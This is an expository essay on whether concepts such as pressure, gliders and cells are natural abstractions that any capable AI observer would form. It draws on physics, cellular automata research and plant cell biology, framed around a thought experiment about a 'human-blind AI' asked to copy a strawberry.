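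Wentworth replied that pressure is natural even for that person. Suppose she measures the gas now and wants to predict where her molecule will be later. Pressure, volume and temperature contain practically everything about the earlier state that helps to predict the later one, and the molecule's position is part of the later state. So these three numbers are the best summary for her purpose too. He allowed an exception if she cares only about, say, the tenth binary digit of the position, because then nothing she measures will help and she needs no summary.

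Soto wasn't convinced. We can sort the possible detailed states of the gas by pressure or by the position of one molecule, and the resulting groups are quite different. We can infer almost nothing about the molecule's position from the pressure, so he saw no reason to treat pressure as the privileged way to sort.

Wentworth answered that observers can't freely choose what to track. Their instruments determine which states they can tell apart, and no instrument is infinitely precise. Chaos then makes whatever they knew about a single molecule useless for prediction. Suppose each collision multiplies a small error in the molecule's position by 100. Twenty extra decimal places of precision would extend the forecast by only ten collisions, which a molecule of air goes through in a nanosecond or two. After that, pressure, volume and temperature predict the gas's behavior as well as anything the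 observer could have recorded, so the observer can only choose whether to keep even less information.

Soto then restated the position, and Wentworth said it all sounded right. An observer starts with the distinctions her senses can make, and a natural summary keeps nearly all the useful information in them. An observer with different senses starts with different distinctions and may end up with different summaries. Goals may also matter if we ask for the best summary for one particular quantity rather than for everything the observer can track.

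The theorems on natural latents are compatible with this concession because they apply only when observers make the same predictions about the same parts of the world, and an AI with unfamiliar instruments might not do so.

### What the observer chooses and what physics settles

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that the observer's choice of what to measure is subjective, but that the dynamics then determine the best way to group histories of those measurements. Two histories belong in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. No coarser grouping predicts as well, and any other grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides these groups. Shalizi and Moore reject the view that large-scale quantities only reflect ignorance, pointing out that it implies an ice cube would melt when somebody became sufficiently ignorant of it.

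An observer's current measurements are sometimes not enough to predict later ones. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields it experienced earlier. The observer can either remember those fields or measure the magnetisation, which makes remembering them unnecessary. Observers with poor instruments therefore have a reason to build better ones, but only until their current readings predict future readings as well as the whole history would. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas near equilibrium already do this, so someone who measures only these has no reason to look for molecules.

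Two observers can therefore stop at different levels of detail. *Coarse grains*, a paper on how large-scale order emerges, considers an observer who can tell isotopes apart and so describes the same material differently from one who can't. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, gives a similar example with a box of air. If the air pushes on a single piston, one entropy function describes its behaviour. If it pushes on two pistons, one with a filter that lets oxygen through and one with a filter that lets nitrogen through, we need a different entropy function. Which function we need depends on whether something physical responds to oxygen and nitrogen separately, not on what anybody knows about the mixture.

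The precision of an observer's instruments also matters. In *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics*, Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2025) calculate what happens when an instrument can't separate neighbouring energy levels. If two of these levels lie at 0 and 1, in units of the thermal energy, their method assigns both an energy of about 0.38. A coarse instrument can make an irreversible process look reversible and change how much work it appears to yield. Yet the second law and several other relations between these quantities keep the same form whatever the instrument's precision. Two observers may therefore disagree about how much work a gas did, but both need the concept of work.

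### Can a capable mind pick up whatever it lacks?

Wentworth hopes to find natural concepts inside an AI and use them to redirect it. Soto asked why he wasn't worried that the concepts would shift with the AI's goals. For example, an AI might develop a goal about some tiny molecular pattern and reshape its concepts to track that pattern.

Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. He gave the example of a board game whose players learn only late what counts as winning. Until then, they do best to collect resources, gather information and build tools useful under many rules. They also need many concepts, since they can't tell which ones will matter. He was drawing on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which gives conditions under which the best and simplest controller must build an internal model of the system it controls. Its main idea is that an information bottleneck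 can force a controller to use a model.

On this view, a generally intelligent agent can acquire any natural concept when it needs to, though it doesn't have all of them. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras. Soto thought it reasonable to expect that observers who keep extending their senses like this will end up with similar concepts, though he wanted more quantitative arguments.

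A reader of the conversation objected that Wentworth had conflated the ability to form a concept from your own observations with the ability to understand a concept that somebody else uses. Concepts build on other concepts, so understanding someone else's may require learning many layers of them first. This difficulty doesn't appear in the gas example because a gas has only one useful summary and no intermediate levels. The reader also doubted that anyone except a religious Jew would naturally develop the category "kosher animal".

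A human-blind AI may also have no reason to form the category "strawberry", even if it can. If it is ordered to copy a strawberry, it still can't tell from the order which of the many possible categories people have in mind. So Wentworth's argument works best for concepts that help with almost any large project, such as energy, and is weaker for a category that matters mainly to those who already want the thing it describes.

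### A game with 36 squares

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, takes the stronger position that when two systems share concepts, this is almost entirely because the systems are similar. To show this, he changes one feature at a time. If one system has a colour camera and the other an otherwise identical black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. A tarantula won't acquire the concept "Bulgaria" even if we show it lectures on Bulgarian history.

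A defender of natural abstractions can explain away each case by saying that the sensors, surroundings or brains were too different. Harwood worries that with enough of these exceptions, the hypothesis will be reduced to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Harwood's best example is a game on a six-by-six grid, where each square starts out randomly black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of any square. Player A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B gets a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the four-by-four middle. If both need short programs, Harwood expects A to use the categories "top half" and "bottom half" and B to use "rim" and "middle". A player with plenty of memory could instead store a separate rule for each square and use none of these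 categories.

The choice of category makes a big difference to the score. If B could only paint each half a single colour, it would score at most 20 points out of 36. If A could only paint the rim one colour and the middle another, it would always score 18, the average for a random board.

But this game has no structure for the players to discover. The squares start out independent, so no informative variable can be redundant over them, and neither player's categories are natural latents of the starting board. The game shows that categories come from goals when the world has no structure to base them on, but not that goals would override existing structure, such as that in a gas.

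Replying to Harwood in the comments, Wentworth agreed that two systems must share most of their environment but denied that they need similar sensors or goals. He said that different sensors matter less as systems become more capable, and that people did eventually find infrared and radio waves useful. He also accepted that the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false if systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge, even though their goals called for general abilities and they had acquired them. He expects narrower systems to use different parts of a single discrete set of natural concepts.

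Wentworth added that a system could do without natural concepts, but only by using enormous resources, for example to simulate everything at the quantum level or to go through exponentially more training. In his view, natural concepts make it possible to reason both efficiently and correctly.

Another reader suggested putting both players on the same board. To predict B's moves, A would then have to learn about the rim and the middle, even if they were useless for its own score. This is a good reply to Harwood, and it explains why an ordinary AI would need the category "strawberry" even if people had invented it, because shoppers, growers and cooks all act on it. But the builders of a human-blind AI have deliberately prevented it from learning the category this way, so it would need some other reason to form it.

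Harwood also relayed a suggestion that could preserve a weaker version of the hypothesis. Small changes in a system's goals might change its concepts only slightly, with only very different goals leading to very different concepts. He hadn't come across any work that tested this. In the winter of 2025–26, Adragna, a research fellow in the same field, was still investigating how natural abstractions could be universal and yet depend on the observer and its goals.

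### Does every grouping affect equally many others?

Soto thinks pressure does not affect more things than other groupings of physical states do, because for any grouping we pick, we can construct just as many others that it affects. In *Why does generalization work?*, Soto (2024) develops the idea further, arguing that pressure matters to us because it can kill us, and that it can kill us because we are the same sort of large-scale pattern. A universe that looks like pure noise to us might be full of other patterns that track regularities we can't see.

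We can test the counting claim on a small system. There are 35 ways to split eight equally likely states into two groups of four. Each split carries some information about exactly 16 of the others and none about the remaining 18. Because these counts are the same for every split, Soto is right about a system that doesn't change over time.

The result changes once the system moves. Suppose again that a molecule is in one of two rooms, but that each room has only two spots, left and right, and the molecule jumps to a random spot in the same room at every step. There are seven ways to divide these four states into two groups. Knowing which room the molecule is in now gives us information about five of the seven groupings at the next step. We know the room for certain, and we can partly predict each of the four groupings that separate one spot from the other three. Knowing only whether the molecule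 is on the left or the right now gives us no information about any of the seven at the next step.

Soto could reply that the laws of classical mechanics are deterministic and reversible, so every grouping of present states perfectly predicts exactly one grouping of later states. This makes the count equal again. But chaos usually scatters a simple grouping into an intricate pattern of states that no realistic instrument could tell apart.

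Rovelli's example shows both the strength and the limits of Soto's objection. Many numbered balls bounce around in a box, and we paint red every ball that is in the left half at the start. As the balls mix, the red ones spread out, so entropy rises for an observer who responds only to the average position of the red balls. If we instead paint the balls that will be in the left half at the end, entropy falls during the same motion. Rovelli conjectures that almost any motion of a sufficiently rich system looks orderly at the start under some grouping. He suggests that the low entropy of the early universe may reflect the way we interact with it.

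Such observers are possible in principle but would require a lot of resources. An observer needs one bit per ball to record which balls are red, and it must interact with only those balls. Rovelli creates his observers by imagining a small extra ball for every possible subset, each with its own law of attraction. For just 100 balls, this would take about 10³⁰ extra ones. Real forces depend on properties like mass and charge, and no known force acts only on the members of an arbitrary list. So the objection shows that counting can't rule out strange groupings, but observers with limited memory who are made of ordinary matter could hardly use most of them. People and a human-blind AI would both be observers of this kind. Soto himself suspected that dependence on the observer would not be a serious obstacle in practice.

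### Coarse-graining and scale

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg (2026) disputes even the example of the gas. She argues that we can't get its large-scale variables from the physics alone, because deriving them requires choices that different observers could make differently. She also attributes much of the agreement among today's AI systems to their training on data that people selected.

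One of these choices arises in the definition of entropy. Boltzmann's entropy counts the detailed states that look the same on a large scale, but positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists have to divide them into cells to count the states. The size of the cells is arbitrary in classical physics. This does little harm to Wentworth's case, because halving the volume of the cells for each molecule adds one bit of entropy per molecule to every large-scale state and leaves the differences between those states the same. Rovelli also notes that quantum theory provides a natural unit of cell volume.

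Stakenborg has a better point about the growth of entropy. If we calculate entropy from the exact probability distribution over detailed states, it never changes. It increases only in a coarse-grained description, so its growth depends on which differences the description ignores. This is essentially what Wentworth conceded to Soto. Stakenborg adds that physicists can explain why entropy grows towards the future only by assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. But that assumption is about the universe, so if it is true, it is true for every observer.

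She also argues that temperature has no single physical basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature although they consist of entirely different things. The test for natural latents requires only mediation and redundancy within each system, so a concept can pass it without a common physical basis. If anything, a concept that still works after we swap one material for another seems more robust.

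Stakenborg's argument about scale is the hardest to answer. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and one theory doesn't always turn smoothly into another as the scale changes. For example, light with a very short wavelength travels almost exactly in straight rays. But where many rays bunch together, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while real light forms a pattern of fine fringes. Small corrections to the ray theory don't produce these fringes. Stakenborg concludes that physics may be a patchwork in which each scale has its own objects and causes. If so, an AI that learned about the world at one scale might have concepts with no counterpart at another.

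If she is right, we shouldn't expect one list of natural categories to cover every scale, but each scale could still have its own. Shalizi and Moore illustrate this with a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure. Its internal energy fluctuates slightly, and specifying the current value takes 33.3 bits. About 28.9 of those bits, or 87%, help to predict the value a millisecond later. Specifying the full microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Only half of them help to predict the microstate a nanosecond later, and almost none would help over a millisecond. We use the two descriptions to answer different questions, but once we have chosen the question and the timescale, physics determines how well each description predicts.

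The wording of the strawberry task specifies a scale, so the AI doesn't have to choose one, as long as it can work out which scale "cellular" refers to.

### One bit for four states

Goals can also influence categories when memory is limited. A lossless summary works for every goal because it keeps everything that could matter, but a lossy summary leaves something out, and the least harmful omission depends on what the summary is for.

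Suppose a greenhouse is either warm or cold and either humid or dry, with all four combinations equally likely. Conditions don't change overnight, and someone leaves a note in the evening for whoever comes in the next morning. A two-bit note can record both facts, which is enough for anyone, but a one-bit note has to divide the four states into two groups. Dora loses €3 if she is wrong about the temperature and €1 if she is wrong about the humidity. Emil's losses are the reverse.

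| What the note records | Information kept | Dora's average loss | Emil's average loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm or cold | 1 bit | €0.50 | €1.50 |
| Humid or dry | 1 bit | €1.50 | €0.50 |
| Warm and humid, or anything else | 0.81 bits | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| Warm-humid or cold-dry, or one of the other two | 1 bit | €2.00 | €2.00 |

Dora wants the note to record the temperature, and Emil wants it to record the humidity. Both notes keep exactly one of the two bits, so we can't use information theory to choose between them. Two observers with the same sensors, the same amount of memory and the same greenhouse therefore divide the greenhouse's states differently only because they differ in how bad each mistake is for them.

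The conflict nearly disappears if warmth and humidity usually go together. Suppose the greenhouse is either warm and humid or cold and dry 95% of the time, and the two are equally likely. Dora now loses €0.05 on average with a note about the temperature and €0.15 with one about the humidity, so Emil's preferred note costs her an extra €0.10, compared with a full euro before. For the same reason, differences in goals should have little effect on Boyd's property clusters. If dozens of properties occur together, any of them identifies the cluster well, and observers who care about different properties will draw nearly the same boundary around it.

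Limited memory can also push a system to form general concepts. A reader of Stakenborg's essay described training a model to learn which things occur close together in time. When the model could memorise its training text, it reached 97% accuracy but could apply nothing to new material. When the text was too large to memorise, the same design reached only 42.75% accuracy but learned concepts that also worked on novels it had never seen. This is one person's informal report, but it fits Harwood's point that a player with unlimited memory doesn't need categories.

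### Four changes to try

We can check whether a category depends on the observer by changing the sensors, scale, memory and goal one at a time. We recalculate the mediation and redundancy errors whenever the observations or the parts change.

We might start by replacing a camera with scales, a thermometer or a chemical detector. If the new readings don't determine the category, we should ask whether poor predictions would eventually lead a capable observer to build an instrument whose readings do. Blue passes this weaker check, because someone with a black-and-white camera could discover wavelengths by using a prism. If an AI fails to find a category only because of its sensors, its builders can fix that with better equipment, without telling it anything about people.

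Changing the scale means trying shorter and longer intervals and larger and smaller parts. The result is usually a range of scales, as it was for the molecule's room. The category should hold over the range the task involves. If it holds only at some scales, whoever gives the order must say which.

We can reduce the number of bits the observer can store until it has to drop the category, then repeat the test with other measures of error. A category that survives under many measures until little memory is left probably reflects a real cluster. If it survives under only one, it resembles Dora's note.

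For a human-blind AI, the observer's goal is the most important thing to vary. We should give the observer several unrelated long-term projects, remove people from its surroundings, and see whether the category still improves its predictions. If people remained, any category they act on would pass, including "footwear under $100". If the category helps only an observer who wants the same thing as the people giving the order, better sensors and more memory won't lead the AI to it, and the AI's builders will have to supply the boundary.

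## Trying the method where the physics is fully known: gliders in the Game of Life

Judging whether an accurate model must contain an object is easier when we know the physics completely, as we do in the Game of Life. John Conway published it in 1970, and *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (2026) describes it as arguably the most widely studied cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares that all update together under the same local rule. (Mathematicians usually call the squares "cells", but "square" avoids confusion with living cells.) In the Game of Life, each square is live or dead. A live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step.

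Nothing in these rules refers to an object, yet people who run the game see objects everywhere. The most famous is the glider, which Richard Guy spotted in 1969 while Conway's group was following the growth of another pattern. It consists of five live squares. After four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
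. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

A program that applies the rules square by square predicts all this without a variable for the glider. The strawberry on the kitchen table raises the same difficulty, but in the Game of Life anyone can check the answer by looking at the grid.

### Two sensors on a diagonal

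The Alignment Research Center imagines scientists who can't see the grid and don't know the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal and fire when their own square is live. The center uses made-up numbers in which each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. Instead, this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

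The scientists suppose that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider. A real glider takes 4 × 25 = 100 steps to cover the distance, so it would explain both the delay and the excess. It is a common cause of both firings, and the scientists can infer it without knowing that it is made of five squares.

We can apply the test for natural latents to the variable "a glider is on its way from A to B". It mediates well, because without gliders the two sensors would fire together only by coincidence. But it isn't redundant. When A fires, B follows only one time in ten, so A's reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a glider is on its way, as much as Anna's report left about the coin. Larger parts would fix this. If each sensor covered a patch of seven by seven squares, all five squares of the glider would be visible at either end, and we could recognise it from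 either patch as long as nothing lay in its path. So whether the glider passes the test depends on the size of the parts, even though the physics is the same.

The scientists then train a model that reproduces the sensor readings, and they want to find the glider inside it. The center supposes that the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the squares live, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the two sensors would record. To find the glider, they look for the reason this model produces so many joint firings.

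A crude argument treats the squares as independent. The share of live squares then falls from 10% to about 5% after one step and to less than 1% after two, and nothing connects A with B. The argument improves if we add a chain of events in which the five squares of a glider appear by chance at the start, nothing blocks the path, and the rules carry the pattern over A and then over B. The center estimates the chance of such a start at about 0.004% per square. A simple calculation gives the same figure, since a glider heading in the right direction can start in any of four phases, each needs five live squares, and 4 × 0.1⁵ is 0.004%. With this chain added, the argument predicts forty times as many joint firings as coincidence does, but still fewer than half of those observed.

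The center warns that its estimate leaves out gliders that form later, which seem to be the important ones. According to *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata* (2026), gliders in random dynamics come from local collisions and are not present in the starting grid. Their frequency depends on how many starting arrangements eventually produce one, which people can estimate only by simulation. Anyone who relies on a wrong explanation of how gliders begin will also fail to recognise most of them.

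### Guns, acorns and a threshold

Once the scientists have an explanation, they can ask whether a particular joint firing was due to a glider by checking whether the events in the explanation happened. The trouble is that joint firings have several possible causes. In the center's example, gliders produce them on 0.004% of steps and coincidence on 0.0001%. Acorns, small patterns that grow for a very long time, produce them on 0.000001%. (The center isn't sure that an acorn could really do this.)

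Coincidences are easy to exclude because they contribute nothing to the excess. Acorns do contribute, so the center sets a threshold. If an explanation covers at least 99.9% of the excess but not the new case, the new case may not be a glider. By the figures above, acorns account for about 0.025% of the excess, so an explanation can leave them out and still meet the threshold. But with a threshold of 99.99%, it would have to include them, and a firing caused by an acorn would count as a glider. The physics is the same under both thresholds, so the scientists have to choose one.

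A threshold below 100% also creates a loophole. Every glider has some rare feature, such as an odd arrangement of live squares far away. An explanation limited to cases without that feature still covers nearly all the excess, so any glider could be flagged as doubtful. The center hopes to close the loophole by ignoring an argument's unused conditions, but it hasn't shown that this can be done in general.

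Glider guns, which are patterns that repeat and send out a glider each cycle, cause a different problem. Their gliders are ordinary but began in an unusual way, and an explanation that includes the usual beginning doesn't cover them. So the scientists have built a detector of anything unusual instead of the glider detector they wanted. The center proposes looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. A gun may also be a common cause, but the glider passing over A comes later, so the scientists should be able to identify it whatever produced it. The center says it doesn't know whether this will work.

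Other cases are harder to call:

- One glider passes over A and a different one passes over B. The center says this is not a glider travelling from A to B.
- A glider hits debris after A, and the collision creates a new glider heading for B. This isn't one either, according to the center.
- A glider hits debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers when it hits a second piece. The center says probably not, unless such accidents were common enough in the training data to matter for the threshold.
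- A machine clears the path ahead of a glider. The center hopes this counts, but the answer depends on exactly how the scientists specified what they were looking for.

In every one of these cases we know the state of each square at each step, so no physical fact is missing. We still have to decide whether "glider" means a pattern of five squares, a pattern that survives the whole journey, or one with a normal history. The center considers history because it wants to tell genuine objects from ones built to fool the sensors. For the same reason, it would refuse to call an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry a strawberry. Someone who only wants to predict the grid doesn't need the distinction, since five squares in the right arrangement move the same way wherever they came from.

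### Grouping pasts by what they predict

The scientists in this story already suspected that something was travelling between their sensors. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that works without such a suspicion. It groups histories as Shalizi and Moore did for macrostates, but separately at every point of the grid.

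Influence in a cellular automaton travels at a limited speed, at most one square per step in the Game of Life. The past light cone of a square is everything that could have affected it, which means the square and its eight neighbours one step ago, a block of five by five squares two steps ago, and so on. Its future light cone is everything that it could go on to affect. Two past cones ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the future cone L⁺:

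P(L⁺ | ℓ₁) = P(L⁺ | ℓ₂).

Each group of equivalent pasts is a local causal state.

Rule 18, a simple automaton, shows what this adds to the raw data. Its squares form a single row, and a square is live at the next step only if it is dead now and exactly one of its two neighbours is live. After a while, long stretches of the row settle into a pattern in which every other square is dead and the squares between them look random. Some dead squares in these stretches have to be dead, while others just happen to be. The two kinds look identical but lead to different predictions about what comes next, so they belong to different causal states. If we label every square by its causal state, the apparent noise becomes a regular checkerboard.

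To find the states, Shalizi and colleagues list all the past cones in the data and count which futures follow each one. They use a standard statistical test to compare each past with the existing groups, and start a new group when none fits. Then they mark each square with the number of bits needed to specify its state, which is −log₂ of the state's frequency. A state that covers half the grid takes 1 bit, and one that covers a thousandth of it takes about 10. Squares with more bits are drawn darker, so rare structures stand out against common backgrounds.

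### What the filters recovered

Shalizi and colleagues ran the same program on several one-dimensional automata. In rules 54 and 110, it found the moving particles that earlier researchers had identified, although the two rules have different particles and backgrounds. A filter built by hand for rule 54 would produce nonsense on rule 110. The program also found particles that people can hardly see, which are only a slight shift in a repeating background. Rules 22 and 146 both look like noise, but in rule 146 the program found separate regions whose boundaries wander.

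They also tried a two-dimensional automaton with four colours that forms rotating spirals. They worked out by hand the kind of energy function a physicist would use to locate defects in the pattern. The automatic measure had a correlation of 0.69 with this function, even though the automatic measure used each square's past and the energy function used only its present surroundings.

A second automatic filter changes a few squares, runs the system forward and measures how far the disturbance spreads. In the spiral automaton, it ranks the centres of the spirals highest and the walls between them lowest, whereas the prediction filter ranks the walls highest. The correlation between the two filters is almost zero. Both reveal the same spirals, so these structures don't seem to be an artefact of either method, but which parts stand out most depends on whether we want to predict the system or influence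 it.

Marking rare squares helps a person see particles, but it doesn't determine where one particle ends or whether two are of the same type. In *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, Rupe and Crutchfield (2018) define the background as a region where the causal states repeat regularly in space and time. They define an object as a patch that breaks this regularity, stays confined in space and persists from one step to the next.

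For rule 54 they found a background of eight states and four kinds of particle, one of which is a temporary union of two others. That isn't obvious from the raw pattern. They compared their method, which used only the data, with an older one that uses the automaton's rule. The results matched exactly for the background and largely for the particles, with some differences in which squares belonged to them.

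Rule 18 was harder because its background is partly random. Rupe and Crutchfield needed past cones eight steps deep, compared with three for rule 54. Removing the background left more than just the particles, so they had to apply their definition of an object as an extra step to isolate the particles. The result again agreed well with the older method, once they accounted for the older method letting a particle grow faster than any influence can travel.

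None of these experiments used the Game of Life. A glider in empty space clearly meets Rupe and Crutchfield's definition, as does a block, a two-by-two group of live squares that never changes. The practical obstacle to using the method there is the amount of data it needs. In a one-dimensional automaton, a past cone three steps deep depends on seven squares, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 different pasts. In the Game of Life, a cone of the same depth depends on 49 squares, so there could be about 560 trillion. Most never occur, but those that do need to occur often enough to estimate what follows them.

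These methods would also treat gliders from a gun like any others if the cones were too short to include the gun. If deeper cones included it, the gun's presence would help predict that more gliders were coming, and the methods could assign its gliders to separate states.

### Clouds, and a glider counted eight ways

Rupe, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DisCo*, applied local causal states beyond toy worlds, to simulated turbulence, film of Jupiter's clouds and a climate simulation. Their largest run processed 89.5 terabytes in 6.6 minutes on a supercomputer. Pasts never repeat exactly in such data, so they first had to group similar ones, and they fixed the number of groups at eight in their performance tests. The output is a map of numbered states, and a person still has to decide which sets of states to call "cyclone" or "atmospheric river".

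They couldn't measure how accurate the map was, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. Even a vortex in a fluid has no generally accepted rigorous definition. The best available evidence is therefore agreement between methods. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reports that causal states and a quite different family of techniques, which break a flow down into characteristic modes, identify the same structures.

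Recent work has reduced the dependence on observed data. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies causal states to rows of interacting magnetic spins, whose main states can be derived analytically. *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (Pita, 2026) starts from the rule itself. For each of the 88 essentially different one-dimensional rules of the simplest type, Pita counts the local arrangements in which neighbouring squares cannot depend on a shared input. This count needs no simulation, and it predicts how common stable, independent regions are when the rule runs, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Because the calculation involves no sensors or goals, this is some of the best evidence that such structure belongs to the physics. However, the method doesn't yet produce a list of objects.

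But even for the glider, researchers have to settle conventions. In *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, Biehl and Virgo (2026) try to describe the Game of Life as a chemistry in which gliders are the molecules. An observer has to decide where molecules can be, when one is present, and which reactions are possible. A glider alternates between two shapes, but each shape can face four ways and has a mirror image. If two patterns count as the same shape only when one is a shifted copy of the other, the glider has 16 shapes. If we treat direction and mirror image as part of the observer's point of view, it has two, which seems more sensible. But a block looks the same from all eight points of view, so we then count it eight times. We also have to say how many of the squares around a glider must be empty.

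These conventions change how we count and describe gliders, but not what happens on the grid. Biehl and Virgo also require that the observer's choices always leave a unique shortest account of what happened to the molecules at each step, and they argue that gliders meet this requirement. Many arbitrary groupings of squares presumably would not.

### What the user still had to choose

| Method | Choices left to the user |
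|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center: search for a common cause | Where to put the sensors, which correlation to explain, how much of it an explanation must cover |
| Shalizi and colleagues: mark squares that are costly to predict | Depth of the light cones, strictness of the statistical test |
| Shalizi and colleagues: disturb squares and watch the effect | How many squares to disturb, how long to watch |
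| Rupe and Crutchfield: departures from a background | Depth of the light cones, which regularities define the background, extra steps if it is partly random |
| Rupe and colleagues: maps of fluids | Depth and speed of the light cones, weight given to older events, number of groups, names for the results |
| Biehl and Virgo: gliders as molecules | Where objects can be, what counts as one, which reactions to allow |

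Some of these choices can be justified by testing. Shalizi and colleagues found that, for one-dimensional automata, cones deeper than two steps often gave the same states as two-step cones, although rule 41 needed five steps. They compare tuning such settings to focusing a microscope. A human-blind AI could check these settings without help by varying them. The 99.9% threshold and the name "cyclone" have no such justification.

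The background is likely to cause more trouble with objects that are harder to pick out. A glider is easy to find because it crosses empty space. Nobody has found a regular background in rule 30, which looks much like rule 18, and Pita notes that we can't define rule 30's particles without one. Living tissue has no empty space between its parts and no exactly repeating pattern, so a method that defines objects as departures from a background would need a much looser definition of a background.

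The other difficulty is choosing among the results. A method that worked on a kitchen table would presumably return a great many structures, most of them with no name in any language, so the operators would still have to indicate which one they wanted. The two sensors suggest a way to do this without words. The scientists singled out gliders using only two strings of bits and a request to explain why they matched, but somebody who cared about gliders had to put the sensors on the right diagonal.

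## Testing "cell": does physics pick out one boundary?

A glider has no membrane, so we can find it only as a pattern that stands out from its background. But a living cell has a fatty membrane around it, less than ten nanometres thick, which a human-blind AI could look for directly.

Biologists also recognise cells by other physical marks. The concentrations of many substances differ sharply between the inside and outside of a cell, and the cell uses energy to maintain the difference. One nucleus holds the organism's genetic instructions and controls what the cell makes. (Bacteria have no nucleus, and their DNA is loose in the cell.) The cell also grows and divides as a unit. All these marks can be described without mentioning people, and they pick out the same object in a free-living amoeba, but not in the flesh of a strawberry.

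### How long a molecule stays inside

Heat keeps dissolved molecules moving at random. *An update on passive transport in and out of plant cells* (Tomkins, Hughes and Morris, 2021) gives the example of a small molecule that takes about half a second to drift 10 micrometres, roughly the width of a small plant cell. The time grows with the square of the distance, so the same molecule needs about six days to drift a centimetre. Crowding inside a real cell slows molecules down, but the dissolved contents of a small cell should still mix within seconds.

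Leaving the cell takes much longer. In a spherical cell of radius r, a molecule stays for r/(3P) on average, where P is the membrane's permeability, expressed as a speed. Textbook values for potassium in plant membranes are of the order of a nanometre per second. A potassium ion therefore stays in a cell 10 micrometres across for roughly half an hour, more than 3,000 times as long as it takes to cross it.

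This is the same situation as the molecule in two rooms joined by a pinhole. In ten seconds the ion has time to cross the cell about twenty times, so its starting position no longer helps to predict where in the cell it is. But it has only a 0.6% chance of having left, which leaves about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about which side of the membrane it will be on. So "inside this cell" is close to being a natural latent between the ion's earlier and later states over ten seconds, but not over a day, because the ion then has plenty of time to leave.

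A cell's potassium level lasts much longer than any one potassium ion stays inside, because others replace those that leave. The inside of a plant cell is typically about 116 millivolts negative relative to the outside, which attracts positive ions. For an ion with a single positive charge, such as potassium, every 58 millivolts can maintain a tenfold difference in concentration, so the voltage alone can keep potassium 100 times as concentrated inside as outside.

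Calcium is further from balance. Its ions carry two charges, so the same voltage would make calcium 10,000 times as concentrated inside the cell as outside if nothing opposed it. Tomkins and colleagues report that free calcium is instead 10,000 to 100,000 times as concentrated outside. The cell therefore keeps the ratio of inside to outside calcium between a hundred million and a billion times lower than it would be at balance.

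Moving a mole of calcium ions out of the cell takes about 45 to 51 kilojoules, with 23 to 29 needed to overcome the difference in concentration and 22 to overcome the voltage. Breaking down a mole of ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, releases around 56 kilojoules. This agrees well with Tomkins and colleagues' figure of about one ATP molecule for each calcium ion.

An accurate model of a living cell would have to account for this use of energy at the membrane. It would also distinguish the cell from one that has just died, which may still have its wall and membrane but loses the voltage and the calcium difference.

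### Many cells or one connected volume?

These figures leave out the connections between a strawberry's flesh cells. Thin channels called plasmodesmata run through the walls between neighbouring plant cells. For small soluble molecules, they are "essentially holes between cells", as Christine Faulkner writes in *Fifteen compelling open questions in plant cell biology*. Nobody has found a plant without them. Mutants that can't form working plasmodesmata die as embryos or seedlings, according to *From plasmodesma geometry to effective symplasmic permeability through biophysical modelling* (Deinum, Mulder and Benitez-Alfonso, 2019).

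The holes do limit the size of what can pass through. *Flowers under pressure*, a review of how flowers regulate the pressure in their cells, puts the limit at about 700 to 800 daltons in leaf tissue. A dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. Potassium ions, calcium ions and table sugar (342 daltons) are well below the limit, but most proteins weigh tens of thousands of daltons and can't get through unaided.

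Deinum and colleagues model the geometry behind this limit. A strand of membrane runs along the middle of each channel, leaving a ring-shaped gap around it. The largest ball that fits through has a radius equal to half the difference between the neck's radius and the strand's. If the neck's radius is 12 nanometres and the strand's is 8, two of the values they use, the largest ball has a radius of 2 nanometres. Fluorescein, a common dye, has a radius of about 0.5 nanometres and passes easily. Green fluorescent protein, at about 2.5 to 2.8 nanometres, is too big, but would fit if the neck's radius grew by one or two nanometres.

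Plants change the width of these gaps, mainly by adding or removing a carbohydrate called callose in the surrounding wall. Some large molecules also get through by special mechanisms. The protein SHORT-ROOT, for instance, moves from the core of a root into the surrounding tissue, where it helps determine what kinds of cells form.

The walls are only a minor obstacle to small molecules. *Flowers under pressure* puts the permeability of a single wall in a growing root to these molecules at 2.5 to 4.1 micrometres per second, thousands of times the permeability given above for potassium in a membrane. At that rate, a typical small molecule leaves a cell 10 micrometres long through one end wall in about 2.4 to 4 seconds.

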